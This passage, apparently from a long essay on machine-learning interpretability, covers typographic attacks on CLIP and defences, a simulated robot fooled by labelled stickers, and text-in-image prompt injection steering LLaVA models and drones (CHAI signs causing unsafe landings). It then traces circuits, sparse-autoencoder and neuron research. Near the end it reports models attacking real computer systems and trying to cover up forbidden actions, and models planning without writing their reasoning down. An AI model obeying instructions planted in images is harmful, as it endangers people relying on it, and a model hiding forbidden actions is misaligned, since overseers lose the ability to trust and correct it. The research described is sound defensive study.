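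To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. They ranked the heads by this score and went down the list, switching off each head whose removal improved accuracy on attacked images. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by more than one percentage point. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads, and the method required no retraining.

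The defence raised accuracy by up to 22.06 points on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading text and lowered it by less than one point on the normal version. On three sets of real photographs, the gains ranged from 9 to 31 points. There is also causal evidence, since the attacks weakened when Hufe and colleagues made the same heads attend less to the image and strengthened when they made the heads attend more. This is better evidence about the mechanism than the 2021 study offered, but it concerns attention heads in a different architecture and doesn't show what the finance neuron did in RN50x4.

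A lot of the vulnerability remained. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 real photographs, the defended models classified only 62% to 73% of the images correctly. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token before each class name, did worse than Dyslexify on two of the three sets of real photographs but much better on the third, with 83% against Dyslexify's 61%.

The researchers also tested a medical model that classifies skin lesions. Added text lowered its accuracy at detecting melanoma by up to 22%, and the defence recovered up to 19.3%. The defence makes a model worse at reading text, which matters little for classifying skin lesions but would be a problem for a model that has to read road signs or documents. It may also do little for systems such as LLaVA, which use the activations for individual image patches as well as the summary token, because text can still affect the output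 through the patch activations.

### A robot that fetches the sticker

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested what happens when a household robot acts on a misread label. In their simulation, the robot had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to another place. They put a sticker with the object's name along the robot's route, nearer the start than the real object was.

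The robot used the program DETIC to outline the objects in view, and CLIP to compare each outlined region with the name of the target. If the best match scored above 0.28, the robot recorded that item as the target on its internal map. Real targets scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25. The stickers scored in the same range as the real targets, so no threshold could exclude them without also excluding real targets.

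Even without stickers, the robot completed the task in only 10 of 1,199 trials. In another 49, it failed only at the final placement. Iranmanesh and Liu ran the attack on those 59 trials, and the robot picked up the wrong item in 40 of them (67.8%). It took the sticker itself in 37 cases and a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker in the other three. Sometimes it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then came back for it, because the false label was still on the map.

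The forced-choice objection is weaker here because CLIP only scored how well each item matched "cup", without having to choose between "sticker" and "cup". The written word matched about as well as a cup did.

The 67.8% figure is still a poor guide to the risk in real homes. The researchers placed the stickers where the robot would see them clearly, and the simulator didn't model the physics of grasping, so a real gripper might fail to lift a sticker off a table. More importantly, they added CLIP to the robot themselves. The unmodified software relies on DETIC alone, which they say is not vulnerable. They justified the change by pointing to other robots that use CLIP, and confirmed that written labels also fool EmbCLIP, an existing navigation agent.

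### When a model obeys the text

In all these cases, the model misidentifies what is in the picture. Text in a picture can also work as an instruction. A model might correctly recognize a sign and still follow the instruction written on it.

*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) tested this with images containing text meant to make a model answer "sorry". The LLaVA models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters never complied. The 72-billion-parameter model complied in 2% of cases with 8-point type and 68.8% with 20-point type. In the sticky-note test, the larger LLaVA model had been much harder to fool than the smaller ones. The tasks were different, but the results suggest that a better language model can reduce mistakes caused by labels while making written instructions more dangerous, perhaps because it is better at reading and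 following them.

CHAI, an attack on drones and ground vehicles steered by large vision-language models, seems closer to this second type. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, the attackers optimized both the wording and the appearance of signs to make a vehicle issue the wrong command, such as landing on an unsafe roof. The attack succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases in an aerial tracking task and more than 87% in real-world tests with robotic vehicles. The signs took far more preparation than a handwritten note, so these rates aren't comparable with the sticky-note results. Making such a vehicle unable to read would be a poor defence, because it may need information from real road signs. It has to use that information without obeying commands that anyone could post on a sign.

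## The circuits program after the authors separated, 2021-2026

The Circuits thread ended in April 2021. In July the editors of Distill, the journal that had published it, announced a one-year hiatus that they said might become indefinite. The volunteers who ran the journal were burning out, and the editors had begun to doubt that authors needed a journal when they could publish interactive articles themselves. In December 2021 Olah's new team at Anthropic, which was by then studying language models, opened the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for its own research.

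### Neurons in a language model

A transformer language model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word) in the text. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. The neurons are in separate parts of each layer, called MLPs, and together they add

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

to the residual stream. Here a₁ is the first neuron's activation and v₁ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron acquired in training. A researcher can therefore study a neuron from two sides: the texts that make it fire, and what it adds when it does.

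The new thread's first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), examined models with at most two layers of attention and no MLPs, and therefore no MLP neurons. The two-layer models contained "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The team had made little progress on MLP neurons, although MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many of these neurons fired for several unrelated kinds of text, as the cat-and-car neuron had for images. Feature visualization also transferred badly to text, because an optimizer can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word slightly.

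### From neurons to learned features

Anthropic first tried to train models with more readable neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues changed the formula that turns a neuron's total input into its activation, so that the strongest neurons in a layer suppress the weaker ones. The share of neurons for which they could readily find a meaning rose from 35% to 60%, and the models performed about as well as before. But they also found signs that the change made some features clearer by hiding others in small activations spread over many neurons. If so, the remaining 40% would be harder to read than before, and changes of this kind might never make all the neurons readable.

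Superposition offered an explanation, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested it in networks small enough to understand completely. A toy model compresses a list of features, x, into a shorter list and then tries to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. W has fewer rows than columns, so the features can't each have their own dimension. When many features were active at once, the network kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it kept more features than it had dimensions, with some overlap between them. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a plain-language account, describes a model that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. In its simple example, two neurons can encode five concepts if each concept has its own pair of activations, but "dog" and "heart"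 together might then look like "apple".

The experiments showed that small networks use superposition when it improves their performance. They left open whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large language models, a question that became important in 2026.

Other evidence from the period was mixed. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes limited to k neurons to see how few were enough to detect a feature. Early layers tended to spread features over combinations of neurons, but some features in the middle layers, such as whether a text is in French, seemed to each have a dedicated neuron.

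If a model does store features in overlapping directions, a researcher needs a way to recover them. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations x as a combination of learned features:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

The list f is much longer than x. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activity in f, so most entries of f are zero for any one input. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the original model, which is what *Zoom In* called a feature.

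*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this to a one-layer model with 512 neurons and focused on a set of about 4,000 learned features. A rater scored neurons and features without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. However, a one-layer model has only one set of neurons to represent everything it has learned, so its neurons may be unusually hard to interpret.

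In May 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted as many as 34 million features. The team again found individual neurons harder to interpret than features, as Zvi noted in *i am the golden gate bridge*. The best-known feature fired for the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had learned from text alone. The 2024 features resembled the Spider-Man neuron in responding to both words and pictures, but each was a direction across many activations, and the model received the words as text rather than as part of an image.

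### The authors who stayed at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI continued to study individual neurons and tried to automate their interpretation. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2023), they had GPT-4 read passages along with a neuron's activations and write a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to guess the neuron's activations on other passages. The researchers scored each explanation by how well the guesses tracked the real activations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model.

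In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata wrote that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. A low score could mean that a neuron had no short explanation, or that GPT-4 had failed to find or use one. Later work suggests that the explainer contributed to the low scores. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues used a small specialized model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on automated tests the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. *NeuronScope* (2026) used several cooperating AI agents to separate a neuron's different patterns before explaining them, and its explanations predicted activations better than single-pass ones in three open models.

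In June 2024 OpenAI also turned to sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Leo Gao and colleagues, including Goh and Radford, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.

Both groups ended up studying language models with the same tool, so the departure can't explain either choice. It seems to have mattered more for continuity. Anthropic built a large team around Olah and published a series of papers, each starting from a problem the previous one had left unsolved. OpenAI's work was more scattered, and Voss, Petrov and Radford all helped build GPT-4. Anthropic's paper on learned features came eight months before OpenAI's, but Cunningham and colleagues, who belonged to neither company, had published a similar method the same autumn, so the method would probably have reached language models without the split.

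Shan Carter, who was at Observable when the CLIP study came out, later joined Anthropic and co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*. Cammarata eventually went to Goodfire, an interpretability startup whose investors include Anthropic.

### Doubts about learned features

The new method attracted tens of millions of dollars, according to *The Story So Far*. But a sparse autoencoder only approximates the model. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a single layer usually made a language model predict text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Gao, posting as leogao, basically agreed. OpenAI had reported a loss for GPT-4 equivalent to training with about a tenth of the computing power.

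Learned features also gave only modest gains in practical tests. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize harmful prompts about biological weapons. On prompts translated into other languages or encodings, the classifier that used features scored 0.96 and one that used the model's raw activations scored 0.90, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. On other test sets the difference was small, and sometimes raw activations did better. In one comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, the part of the activations that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct worked about as well as the features. The researchers suspected that it still contained remnants of the features.

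Features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. The classifier had learned to treat instructions about academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both this classifier and the one that used raw activations classified almost all of them as safe. Suffixes derived from the raw activations, such as polite thanks, had little effect.

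Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that by December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards direct work on safety problems.

### The return to neurons

Meanwhile, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce and Stanford asked whether neurons really made worse circuits than learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a grammar test. Given a beginning such as "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B had to prefer "have" to "has". The researchers ranked the model's parts by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones as the circuit and set the rest to their average values. They then computed

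faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb, C is the model with only the circuit working normally, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything averaged. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. They also averaged only the circuit, which should remove the behaviour if the circuit isn't missing anything important.

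About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, roughly as few as with learned features. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's output, which adds together the contributions of all the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the individual neurons' activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. Because the neurons are part of the original model, they also leave no unexplained error. However, the experiment measured how many neurons a circuit needs, and the neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to interpret.

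In October, Cammarata made the much broader claim that the early evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata and Olah had found the original example in 2019, when a car feature in InceptionV1 appeared to spread into several dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car signal from that combination. Cammarata now says that nothing reads the combination, and knows of no published second circuit with the right shape.

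Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. This contradicts *Zoom In*, where feature visualization had seemed to rule out a common shape. A good test would be to measure the neuron's response to V shapes on objects that are neither cats nor cars.

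The essay's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but added later improvements in network design, and reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. If superposition were simply the result of a shortage of neurons, the smaller versions should have had more of these mixed neurons. As in 2021, however, a researcher with a stake in the result judged which neurons were interpretable.

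Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata traces this idea to a forgotten subsection of "Multimodal Neurons", which had suggested that conjoined neurons might be left over from early training. The essay's illustration for language models goes from the character 崎 to "-saki", "Miyazaki" and "Nausicaä", again mixing spelling and meaning. The essay's main alternative to superposition therefore comes from the CLIP study, while its case against the old evidence rests on InceptionV1. The essay does not resolve the problem of the missing San Francisco neuron, since a model can have readable neurons and still recognize something that has no neuron of its own.

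For language models, the essay gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. They are based on neuron "poles", where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron with one meaning on each side therefore counts as two single-function poles, although it might be considered polysemantic under a stricter count. The figures also depend on how far down the range of activations the researcher looks. In CLIP's East Africa neuron, for example, medium activations had a different meaning from the strongest ones.

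In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested language-model neurons more formally. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Switching off all but the strongest 7.8% of the activations in those experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant computational role, though the researchers acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

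AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text is usually about something else. More impressively, a model could use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Like feature visualization, this shows that the described content drives the neuron.

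Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied neurons' outputs, meaning what they add to the residual stream. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Anthropic published it on 23 November. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist.

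They used the J-lens to read these contributions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe it as a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers, and note that noise from some positions in the text can corrupt it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without counting towards the 1%. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

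Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether this work was useful. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. By comparing a language model's neurons before and after further training, an auditor could also find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in it. Olah had proposed almost the same exercise, the "auditing game", in 2019.

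### Replies to the neuron studies

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models had so many more neurons that the number needed still rose in every model family that didn't use mixture-of-experts.

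| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 7.8% figure also left out a "shared expert" that processes every token and that Goodfire had not altered. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit. Twelve percent is still sparse, but the study measured only how many neurons matter and did not test whether people can understand them. The result makes it less likely that people could read everything a large model does with one token. It may still be possible to trace a narrow behaviour through a few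 hundred neurons, as Arora and colleagues did.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used. Safety researchers most need explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposed testing them on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is a serious objection, because earlier researchers had found that the explanation of a neuron could change with the dataset. Shone and Dunlap list that finding among the reasons the field gave up on neurons.

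Other critics thought the essay promised too much. Chris Potts of Stanford said it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because people can know what most neurons respond to and still know little about how those neurons produce a model's behaviour.

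After its AI caused security breaches in the summer of 2026, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The outlet also reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

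### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team said explaining neural networks in full was no longer its main aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team now favoured research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss what it is planning. The team had also spent more time investigating why models had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

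Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into readable text were improving. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
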